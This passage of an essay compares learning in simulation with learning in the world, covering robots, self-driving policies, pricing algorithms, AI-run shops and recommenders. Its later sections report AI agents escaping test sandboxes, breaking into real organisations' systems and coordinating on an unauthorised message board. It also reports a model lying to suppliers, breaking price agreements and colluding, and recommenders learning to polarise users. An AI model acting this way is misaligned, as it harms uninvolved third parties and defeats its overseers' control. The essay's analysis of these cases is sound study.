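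Those matches took place in April 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026, Ace played eight current or former ranked professionals and won at least one match against seven of them. Some of these matches were internal assessments without external umpires. In matches with external umpires, Ace faced four of the professionals and beat each at least once. It won all its matches against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world in women's singles, but only a third of those against Ryuzaki, a man whose best ranking was 99th.

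Ace learned its rally policy through reinforcement learning in a simulator that models the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. Each model combines equations with learned corrections. After the 2025 matches, Sony AI used match data to improve all three models and added real opponents' shots to the training. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) reports that policies trained in simulation could go straight into matches. Sony AI does not say how much match data it used.

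Sony AI found the serves through a separate search in simulation, not through reinforcement learning, then tried them on the robot and dropped those that failed. At first, every simulated serve used the same ball toss. When Sony AI varied the toss in simulation, far fewer serves failed on the robot, which is evidence for the idea behind domain randomisation.

Better simulation was only one reason for Ace's progress. Between the two sets of matches, Sony AI also enlarged the network, fitted stronger motors, removed over 4 kg from the robot and sped up its ball detection. Ace also has advantages over people. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives its response time as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite players, and Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) mentions nine cameras around the court.

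*PACE* (2025) describes a humanoid robot whose table tennis policy moved from simulation to hardware without further training. The robot still reached the ball reliably, but it returned the ball less accurately than in simulation. A machine served it 31 balls, all within the range of speeds it had met in training. It hit 29 of them but returned only 19 to the table, a lower success rate than in simulation. *PACE* attributes the drop partly to the ankles, where a small error becomes a large error at the paddle, because the simulator modelled them with a different mechanism from the real one.

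### Driving that has stayed in simulation

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to control cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy learned through self-play, in which copies of a policy act among one another. It covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days and used no recordings of human driving. It then beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them.

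Two of the benchmarks are simulations that use scenes from real roads, including sensor errors such as missing traffic lights. In one of them, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged it to blame for only five. They traced most of the others to simulated vehicles that swerved into its car or to scenes that began with a collision under way. Simulator faults can therefore make a policy look worse than it is, as well as better.

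In the most quoted result, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this in their own simulator, with less random disturbance than in training and with every road user set to prioritise safety. For reference, they mention that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but those drivers share the road with other people, some of whom are drunk, in a hurry or lost.

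The Gigaflow work did not involve a physical car. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so it did not have to detect them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that transfer has to come before any claim about the physical world. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds perception and reports that driving learned from simulated images carries over to real-world observations after light adaptation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results, aimed at driving in the city of Tartu, in which the models did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

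### Simulators that are themselves learned

Programmers can train a neural network to predict what follows each action, using recorded data, instead of writing a simulator's physics by hand. They can then train a policy on the network's predictions. Roboticists call such a network a world model. Because it learns from real data, it may have a smaller reality gap than a hand-written simulator, but Aljalbout and colleagues list serious problems, including the need for a lot of data and poor results in new environments.

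Errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the one before. If a network has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, and one mistake spoils every later prediction, the network has only a 37% chance of predicting all of 100 steps correctly.

A policy can exploit errors in a learned simulator without any intention to cheat. Suppose ten routes through a hospital are all worth 5, but the simulator overrates or underrates each by 2, at random. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, so training will almost certainly settle on a route that looks worth 7 but is worth 5. With more routes to choose from, training is more likely to find a large error.

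Missing records are more dangerous than random errors. If the hospital has always kept its trolleys away from the stairs, the records contain no falls, and the network may predict that the floor continues. The stairs would then look like a short cut. Aljalbout and colleagues report that a model that is most accurate where rewards are high works better than one that is equally accurate everywhere. This makes sense because a policy mostly leads the agent to states where the predicted rewards are high.

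The simulators for Swift and Ace used learning more sparingly, to correct equations that engineers had written. The success of Swift and Ace is good evidence for learned corrections, but it provides little evidence about policies trained in a fully learned simulator.

### What a simulator leaves out even when transfer works

When Swift crashed in simulation, it lost 5 points of reward and the episode ended. Its first round of training lasted 100 million steps, in episodes of at most 1,500 steps, so it went through at least 66,000 episodes. With a real drone, each early crash could have meant a repair or a new drone.

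Nobody could let a policy learn to drive on public roads the way Gigaflow's cars learned in simulation. Early in training, they left their lanes and hit things. Even people who can already drive would have about 1,900 crashes in 1.6 billion km, at the American rate of one reported crash per 829,000 km.

A simulated part also stays new unless somebody programs it to wear out. A trolley can make a million simulated deliveries on the same perfect wheels, but a real trolley's wheels wear down as it learns, so it has to keep adjusting. Some philosophers think that losses an agent can't undo are part of what makes it an agent, so for them these omissions matter even if the finished policy works perfectly.

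The physical successes also come from settings that are unusually predictable or easy to reset. The gates on Swift's race course did not move. In table tennis, a lost point does little harm, and the next one begins with a fresh serve. The system in *Robotic Table Tennis* (2023) reset itself with an automatic supply of balls, so it could train on hardware without people. A robot that makes a mistake in a hospital corridor can't restart from the same conditions.

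### Limits of engineering or limits of agency?

One can reply that these are all engineering problems. Engineers can model a battery, measure a delay or add worn wheels to a simulator, and Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy can transfer well from an imperfect simulator. Similarly, a woman who learned to drive in a hot country may skid on her first icy road because she lacks practice on ice, but nobody would say that she had not been an agent until then.

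I find this reply convincing about failures of transfer, but it has a weak point.

The woman will probably notice the skid and slow down, even if nobody has told her about ice. Swift had no comparable response to a change in lighting. Adaptive policies narrow this difference, but engineers can only vary the conditions they think of, and some problems in a hospital will have causes that nobody anticipated.

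To help show whether a skill is tied to its simulator, engineers could save copies of a policy throughout its training and test each copy both in simulation and on a robot, which would take fairly little effort. Suppose three copies score 70, 80 and 90 in simulation and 40, 50 and 60 on the robot. Every copy scores lower on the robot, but each improvement carries over in full, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. If the robot scores were 40, 50 and 45, the last stage of training would have taught the policy something about the simulator that was no use outside it.

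A more demanding experiment would train one group of small robots on hardware, a second in an ordinary simulator and a third in a simulator with widely varied physics, until all three did equally well on ordinary deliveries with real robots. The engineers would then freeze the policies and introduce changes that no group had met, such as a loose wheel, a ramp or a fogged camera.

If all three groups coped equally well, where they had learned would seem not to matter. If the hardware group did better than the second group but no better than the third, the benefit would have come from variety, which a simulator can supply. The hardware group would have to beat both, and keep its lead as the simulators improved, to give good reason to think that physical experience teaches something simulation can't. Even then, the result would show a difference in skill, which would count as a difference in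 agency only for people whose definition of agency includes coping with the unexpected.

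## What changes when the environment contains people?

Unlike the building, the nurses in a hospital learn how the trolley drives. Once they notice that it always stops for people, they may stop making way for it. If they stop, the trolley will deliver less than it did in its first week, even though its policy and the building are the same.

People also bargain, and some cheat. A ward that wants its supplies first could post someone in the corridor to hold up deliveries to the others. An agent can also wrong people without injuring them, which it can't do to objects. If the trolley serves one ward late every day, the patients there have a fair complaint even if none of them comes to harm. Dealing with the trolley can also change what people want. Patients who used to enjoy a chat with the porter may come to prefer a delivery without one.

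The basic theory of reinforcement learning treats the environment as one fixed function. In principle, this function can account for people who remember past events, but only if the state includes what they remember. Otherwise, if nurses remember last week, the same action at the same junction will have different results this week. No engineer can write down everything the nurses remember, so simulations replace people with something simpler.

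### Prices in a simulated market

The simplest replacement for people in a simulated environment is an equation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built a market in which two Q-learning programs sell similar products and an equation replaces the customers. In each period, both programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each program's reward is its profit. The programs can't communicate, and they start with no information about the market.

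The share of customers who buy from seller i is

share_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / (1 + Σ_j e^((a − p_j)/μ))

where p_i is the seller's price, a is the quality of the products, μ is how different the products seem to customers, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Calvano and colleagues set a to 2, μ to 0.25 and the cost of each item to 1. Profits per potential customer then work out as follows:

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
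| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 6% |
| Both charge 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 25% |
| A charges 1.6, B charges 1.9 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 13% |

A single owner of both products would charge about 1.9, and the competitive price is close to 1.5. Both sellers earn more at 1.9 than at 1.5, but at 1.9 each can gain for one period by undercutting the other. If they keep undercutting, they end up near 1.5.

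Calvano and colleagues measured how far the programs got from competition towards monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain was between 70% and 90% for two sellers, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. In the setting Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

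High prices might be a sign of collusion, or the programs might just have failed to learn that undercutting pays. To find out which, the researchers waited until learning had settled and then forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The other seller cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had therefore learned to deter price cuts by punishing them, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

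The threat's effect depends on how much weight the sellers give later profits. With a discount factor of 0.95 the gain was over 80%, but with a discount factor of 0.35 it was only 16%. A seller that charges 1.9 gives up a quick profit because of what its rival would do next, so its learning responds to later consequences, as Butlin's definition of an agent requires. However, the market is simulated and has no human buyers, so nobody actually overpays.

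Learning was also extremely slow, taking 850,000 periods on average with mid-range settings for learning and exploration. A seller that set one price an hour would need about 97 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices much faster in some runs of the same kind of market, which removes one reason to think the result could never matter outside a simulation.

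### Prices at German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect among petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there have to report every price change to the authorities, so the researchers had detailed price data, but they did not know which stations used the software.

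The researchers inferred which stations had adopted algorithmic pricing from changes in the stations' behaviour. Two of them describe the method in a summary with the same main title as the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The team measured how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it responded to the oil price and to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them with shifts in the summer of 2017.

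A station with a good manager might both adopt the software and earn more for other reasons. To separate the software's effect from the manager's, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's decision to support the software should not depend on who manages one station.

By this method, adoption raised margins (the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price) by roughly 15%. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing, which suggests that the software did more than predict demand well. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and they were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

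In an early draft that Assad and colleagues circulated in 2021, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank, in markets with two stations that both adopted the software. The draft used three measures of behaviour to identify adopters, which only partly overlapped with the four used later, and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. Its estimate of the average rise in margins was 9%, compared with 15% in the later version. The average therefore depends a good deal on which stations are guessed to be adopters, but in both versions, margins rose in two-station markets only when both stations used the software.

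Some details resemble the simulation. Where all stations had adopted the programs, a station was more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. According to the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted, as they might if the programs were learning.

Even so, the study can't show which algorithm the stations used. Suppliers say little about how their programs work, and Clark and Ershov note that nobody directly observes which program each competitor uses. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, as widely adopted in Germany, but that doesn't identify the program at any particular station. If competing stations bought the same software, the supplier could have coordinated their prices without any program learning to punish another. A programmer could also have written the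 rule "match any price cut at once" by hand.

The timing is inconclusive. A station that changed its price ten times a day would set only 3,650 prices in a year, far too few for Calvano and colleagues' programs to learn from scratch. But suppliers first train their software on past prices, so it may need much less time.

A driver pays the same €2 whether someone wrote the program's rule by hand or the program discovered it from its profits. The difference matters for the question of agency, because a program that discovered the rule could be an agent on Butlin's view, while one that follows a hand-written rule has learned nothing.

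Prices do not necessarily rise when sellers use algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) considers sellers that choose both prices and advertising bids. Its data from Amazon are consistent with lower prices in markets where searching is difficult for shoppers and more sellers use algorithms.

### When people can overrule the algorithm

In Calvano and colleagues' market, every seller is a program. In a real firm, someone decides whether to use the program and may be able to overrule it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested the effects of such human decisions in a laboratory with 300 people playing sellers. The customers were still a program, which bought from whoever was cheaper, at any price up to 4.

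The researchers took a Q-learning program that had learned to collude in simulation and froze its policy. The program starts at 4, the monopoly price, and stays there as long as both sellers charge 4. If the other seller undercuts it, it drops to 1. It goes back to 4 only after a round in which both sellers charged 1.

A seller can't profit by undercutting this program. Two copies of the program always charge 4, so each earns 240 over two rounds. A seller who cuts to 3 in the first round earns 180, but only 30 in the second, when both charge 1, for a total of 210.

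The participants knew that the program could raise their profits, and they had practised against it. One group set prices without help. In another, each person could hand all decisions to the program before a game began. In a third, people could ask the program for recommendations and were free to ignore them. Each person played five games of many rounds.

| Group | Average market price in the first game | Average market price in the last game |
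| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| People who could hand over to the program | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| People who could take or ignore its advice | 2.09 | 2.22 |

By the last game, the collusive program had led to lower prices than people reached without it. Many people chose not to use it, so about half the markets in the second group had one person and one program. People undercut the program, and it punished them. The price could return to 4 only if both charged 1 at the same time, which people often failed to do. People playing without the program got better at keeping prices high.

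This is a reason not to assume that programs will behave among people as they do among themselves. It is consistent with the German result, because suppliers of petrol-pricing software say that most of their customers let it run without human intervention. The danger may be greatest where people don't intervene.

### A simulated vending machine and real shops

A shopkeeper makes more kinds of decisions than a pricing program and has to deal with customers who talk. The systems researchers have tested as shopkeepers are language models, which are trained only partly by reinforcement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not train a model specifically for its shop, so profit was a goal in the model's instructions rather than a reward used in its training.

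*Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. Each task is simple, but the models often performed worse over long runs. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the business runs for a simulated year, and the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Suppliers may try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs, which designed the simulation, added these difficulties partly because of what had happened in real shops.

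In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete, each running a vending machine on the same simulated street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times's *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

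The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study only watched each other's prices, whereas these models made an explicit agreement, which competition law already covers. In a real market, customers would have had grounds to complain about the agreement, and suppliers about the lies.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real-world shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, and staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

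Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The model now had records of customers and of what it had paid for stock, and it could browse suppliers' websites. It had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second model acted as its manager. The business largely stopped having weeks with losses and expanded to New York and London.

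Staff kept finding ways to take advantage of the model. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both models were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures trading. Someone else claimed that a department had voted on a name for the manager. The model accepted this without evidence, then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected head of the business. Other staff tried to buy gold bars below market value. When someone reported shoplifting, the model offered that person a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

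Anthropic later gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* a machine of their own. The reporters manipulated the model into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The model that won the simulated competition cheated, whereas the model in the office was usually the one being fooled. The two settings used different models, so this doesn't show that either setting is misleading by itself. But a simulated supplier cheats in ways that a designer or another model has come up with, and it seems unlikely that either would have thought of something like the onion incident.

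People's reactions also changed over time, which makes the improvement in the office hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that by the second trial staff had begun to tire of pressing the model for discounts, although they moved on to other tricks. Some of the rise in profit may therefore have come from customers' boredom rather than a better model, a complication that arises in simulation only if someone programs the customers to get bored.

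### An employer that forgets its own rules

Since April 2026, Andon Labs has also run a physical shop in San Francisco, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. The founders want to find out what the model can't do so they can improve their tests.

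After five months, just over $60,000 was left and the shop had taken in about $20,000, etailment reported in *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The model had cost about $20,000 to run. Rent for five months comes to $37,500, so rent and the model would account for nearly all the money spent, with almost nothing left for wages and stock. Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills separately, so the true loss was probably larger than the budget suggests.

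Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It was generous to its staff, giving time off freely and letting 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. But Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless employees checked that it did. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, welcomed Luna's kindness but noted that more ruthless models had made more profit in tests.

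In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Many managers would have made the same decision, but employees can reasonably object to a manager that overlooks lateness for weeks and then enforces a rule it had forgotten. A profit figure doesn't record that objection, but the firm is still responsible for how its agent treats people.

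The results so far look like this:

| Setting | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated competition, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Average balance of $11,182, the highest of three |
| Office shop, first trial, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Office shops, second trial, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few weeks with losses by the end |
| San Francisco shop, 2026 | Luna, a Claude-based agent | About $20,000 in revenue in five months, at a loss |

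A café in Stockholm fits the pattern of the San Francisco shop. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that there were fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

We cannot conclude from the table that simulated customers are too easy, because the businesses differ. A shop with rent and employees is harder to run than a vending machine, and a human manager might also lose money in Luna's shop. The office shops are the closest match to the simulation, but their customers were colleagues who treated the model partly as a game. A fair comparison would have the same model run a simulated and a real version of one business.

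### Changing what people want

A recommender system, the program that chooses which posts or videos a person sees next, has more influence over what people want than a shop does, because shop customers mostly arrive knowing what they want. A recommender that learns from rewards for long-run engagement can earn more reward by using this influence to change what its users want.

Suppose a user finishes half of the videos in a varied selection. They finish only 40% of angry political videos at first, but after ten of them they develop a taste for them and finish 80%. Over 100 videos, the varied selection gives 50 completed views, while showing only angry political videos gives 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.8 = 76.

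A program that looks only at the next video would choose the varied selection, because 50% is more than 40%, but one that learns from the whole sequence would choose the angry videos. This is like the trolley at the junction, except that the state that makes a high reward reachable is now the user's taste.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found this behaviour in a simulation of political content. Their Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more often. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also trained recommenders on simulated users and found that rewarding long-run engagement could lead the recommenders to manipulate users' preferences. They proposed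 predicting before deployment how a recommender would shift users' preferences, and penalising shifts outside a range that designers consider safe.

In both cases, the researchers decided how the simulated users' preferences could change. The simulations show that a learner will exploit changeable preferences if it finds them, but they don't show how changeable real people's preferences are.

In a field experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

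Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of more than 1,200 users for ten days. Users' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw fewer hostile posts and colder when they saw more.

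In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their opinions on several issues more conservative, but switching users the other way had no comparable effect.

That asymmetry may help explain the earlier Facebook and Instagram result, where the researchers only turned the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was turned off. Unlike a simulated user, a real user may not return to the starting point when the episode ends.

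A feed can change opinions, though the effects in these experiments are modest. None of the three experiments shows that a recommender learned to change opinions because doing so increased its reward. To test that, a platform could assign some users to a recommender trained for the next click and others to one trained for engagement over months, and measure both groups' tastes before and after. If the second group's tastes moved further, and in directions that made those users easier to engage, that would support the simulations' findings.

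### Testing travellers in Greece

A learning system can affect people without such foresight. In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists without enough Covid-19 tests for every arrival, so a system called Eva chose whom to test. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe Eva in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*.

Before arrival, travellers filled in a form with their country and region of origin, age and gender. Eva grouped similar travellers and used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each group. It then sent most tests to groups with high estimates, but saved some for groups with little data. When the results came back, it updated the estimates.

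The researchers estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the height of the season. They also estimate that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as choosing travellers by their countries' published infection figures would have. Greece did not run these alternatives alongside Eva, so the researchers had to calculate what they would have found.

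Because the travellers were real, their test results could show how common infection was among people who chose to fly to Greece from a given country. Neither a simulation nor the country's published figures could have supplied that information. But Eva could also treat real people unfairly, for instance by repeatedly singling out young men from one region because others like them had tested positive.

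Eva is a bandit system, and such systems generally fall outside Butlin's definition because their choices don't change the situation they face next. Eva's choices did have some effect on what it faced next, because Greece also used its estimates to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before departure. But Eva did not learn to choose tests for that effect. A chess program that learns by playing itself meets the definition, though it need not affect anyone.

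| System | Does it learn from where its actions lead? | Who gains or loses directly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess program playing itself | Yes | Nobody |
| Calvano and colleagues' sellers | Yes | Nobody |
| German pricing software | Unknown | Drivers and station owners |
| Eva | No | Travellers and the people they might have infected |
| Recommender trained for the next click | No | Its users |
| Recommender trained for long-run engagement | Yes | Its users |

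The two columns vary independently, so we can't infer much about whether a system matters to people from whether it is an agent in Butlin's sense. A regulator that examined only agents would miss Eva. But the first column still helps to predict what kind of harm to look for. The recommender in the last row has a reason to change its users, while the one above it doesn't, although it may change them by accident.

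### Checking simulated people against real ones

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would best show how far simulated people can stand in for real ones. Andon Labs could have several models run the same small business in a simulation and in several similar real shops, assigning the models to the shops at random and recording the simulation's predictions beforehand.

Simulated customers shouldn't have to be perfect, because no two real shops have the same customers. Suppose the ranking of five models in one real shop predicts their ranking in a second fairly well. If the simulation predicts the second shop's ranking equally well, its customers are good enough for choosing between models. They might still be useless for predicting how much money a shop will make or what will go wrong in it.

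The trial would also have to last for months and include people who were new to the model, since the staff at Anthropic grew tired of old tricks and reporters brought new ones. Petersson (2026), in the talk *Vending-Bench*, suggests another way to add realism, by turning the operating histories of real shops and cafés into repeatable tests. But these histories contain only people's replies to what the first agent did. If Luna granted a day off and a stricter model refuses it, somebody has to simulate the employee's answer to the refusal.

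The missing information is easier to get for pricing. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities should find out which stations use which software, and could test suspicious programs in simulated markets. An authority that did both could compare the simulated margins for each town with the margins drivers pay there. If they matched in most towns, including those where some managers overrule the software, an equation would be an adequate substitute for real drivers in the simulation.

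Preference change is the hardest case. To test whether simulated users change their minds as real ones do, researchers have to change real people's minds. They can do this on a small scale for a few weeks, with consent, as the experiments on X did. But the worry about recommenders is about large changes over years, and no ethics board is likely to approve an experiment designed to produce them.

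## Does the border between simulation and world hold, and can the agent tell?

Researchers use simulated people partly so that mistakes hurt nobody, which works only if the effects stay inside the simulation. But a simulator runs on a physical machine. When the simulated trolley turns right, electrical charges change in the computer's memory and the processor gives off a little heat, so the turn is also a physical event. Engineers design the simulator to keep the turn's important effects inside the program, but they can get this wrong.

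The risk depends on what the agent can output. The trolley in the two-state corridor can send only "left" or "right", and no sequence of those commands will open a network connection. A language model that operates a computer can output almost any command the computer accepts, including some that reach the outside world if the computer has a route to it.

### Agents inside the world they act on

The standard reinforcement-learning loop separates the agent from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it.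 She is made of the same material as everything else, so events can change how she thinks. She also has no fixed screen and controller through which all her observations and actions pass.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". The purest dualistic agent is AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be computing its environment and discards those that contradict what it has observed. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted total of future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but a computer could run any environment AIXI considers, so none of those environments contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI's policy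 as fixed, meaning that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

An embedded agent that reasons about itself also has trouble with "what if?" questions. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and it knows itself so well that it is certain it will take the $5. A common way to evaluate the other choice is to ask how likely an outcome B is, given the action A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain not to take the $10, both numbers on the right are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. The proof is valid, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.

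The Q-learning trolley avoids this trap because it compares stored numbers and never predicts its own choice. People do predict their choices and still take the $10. Being embedded therefore doesn't prevent something from being an agent, although nobody has a complete theory of how embedded agents reason.

Even Alexei is outside only the game, since he is in the same room as the console and could open it or unplug it. A policy playing an Atari game is in the dualistic position only as long as the buttons are the only things it can affect.

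### Exploits that stay inside

An agent can exploit a simulation without affecting anything beyond it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams that played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades. When the hiders learned to lock the ramps, the seekers learned to ride across the floor on top of a box. The simulated physics allowed this, although the designers had not planned it.

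Riding on boxes looks like cheating only to someone who expected the simulation to work like the real world. The seekers had experience only of the simulation and did what it allowed, at no loss to anyone outside it. Baker and colleagues also tested whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything more general. On several tests, agents with this experience learned faster or did better than agents trained from scratch, though not drastically.

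The same is true of a well-known boat-racing agent, which learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. It scored well because its designers had rewarded collecting targets. The exploit left them without a useful racing agent but caused no physical damage.

### A test with a connection left open

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a participant has to break into a computer and retrieve hidden data. Each model's instructions said that its surroundings were a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and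 the company that supplied the exercises had left a connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it affected | What it wrote about the target | Did it stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's systems, including several hundred rows of live data | Eventually, that the system was real; in two runs, that the real company must be part of the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 computers that ran its harmful software, one of them at a security company | That its plan would be wrong on the real internet, and then that it was in a simulation | No |
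| An internal research model | 1 | One company's application | For most of the run, that everything was simulated; later, that the target was real | Yes, once it had written this |

The organisations bore the cost. The two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Mythos 5 is the most instructive case. It correctly wrote in its reasoning that the attack would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then dismissed this possibility, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The date was correct, but Mythos 5 took it as proof that somebody had staged the scene.

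Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. It adds that the models that continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But its more detailed account mentions this assumption for only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. In the other two, the false instruction explains how the attack began but not why it continued.

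Such incidents can also occur when an agent's internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

### Agents that went beyond the test

A larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software faults. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around these limits and began to communicate with one another. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models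 and datasets, where they obtained credentials and some private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company. Neither Hugging Face nor that customer had any part in the test.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents on the board were often stuck. OpenAI reports that 93% of the exercises discussed there were among the 198 (22% of the set) that its models had never solved.

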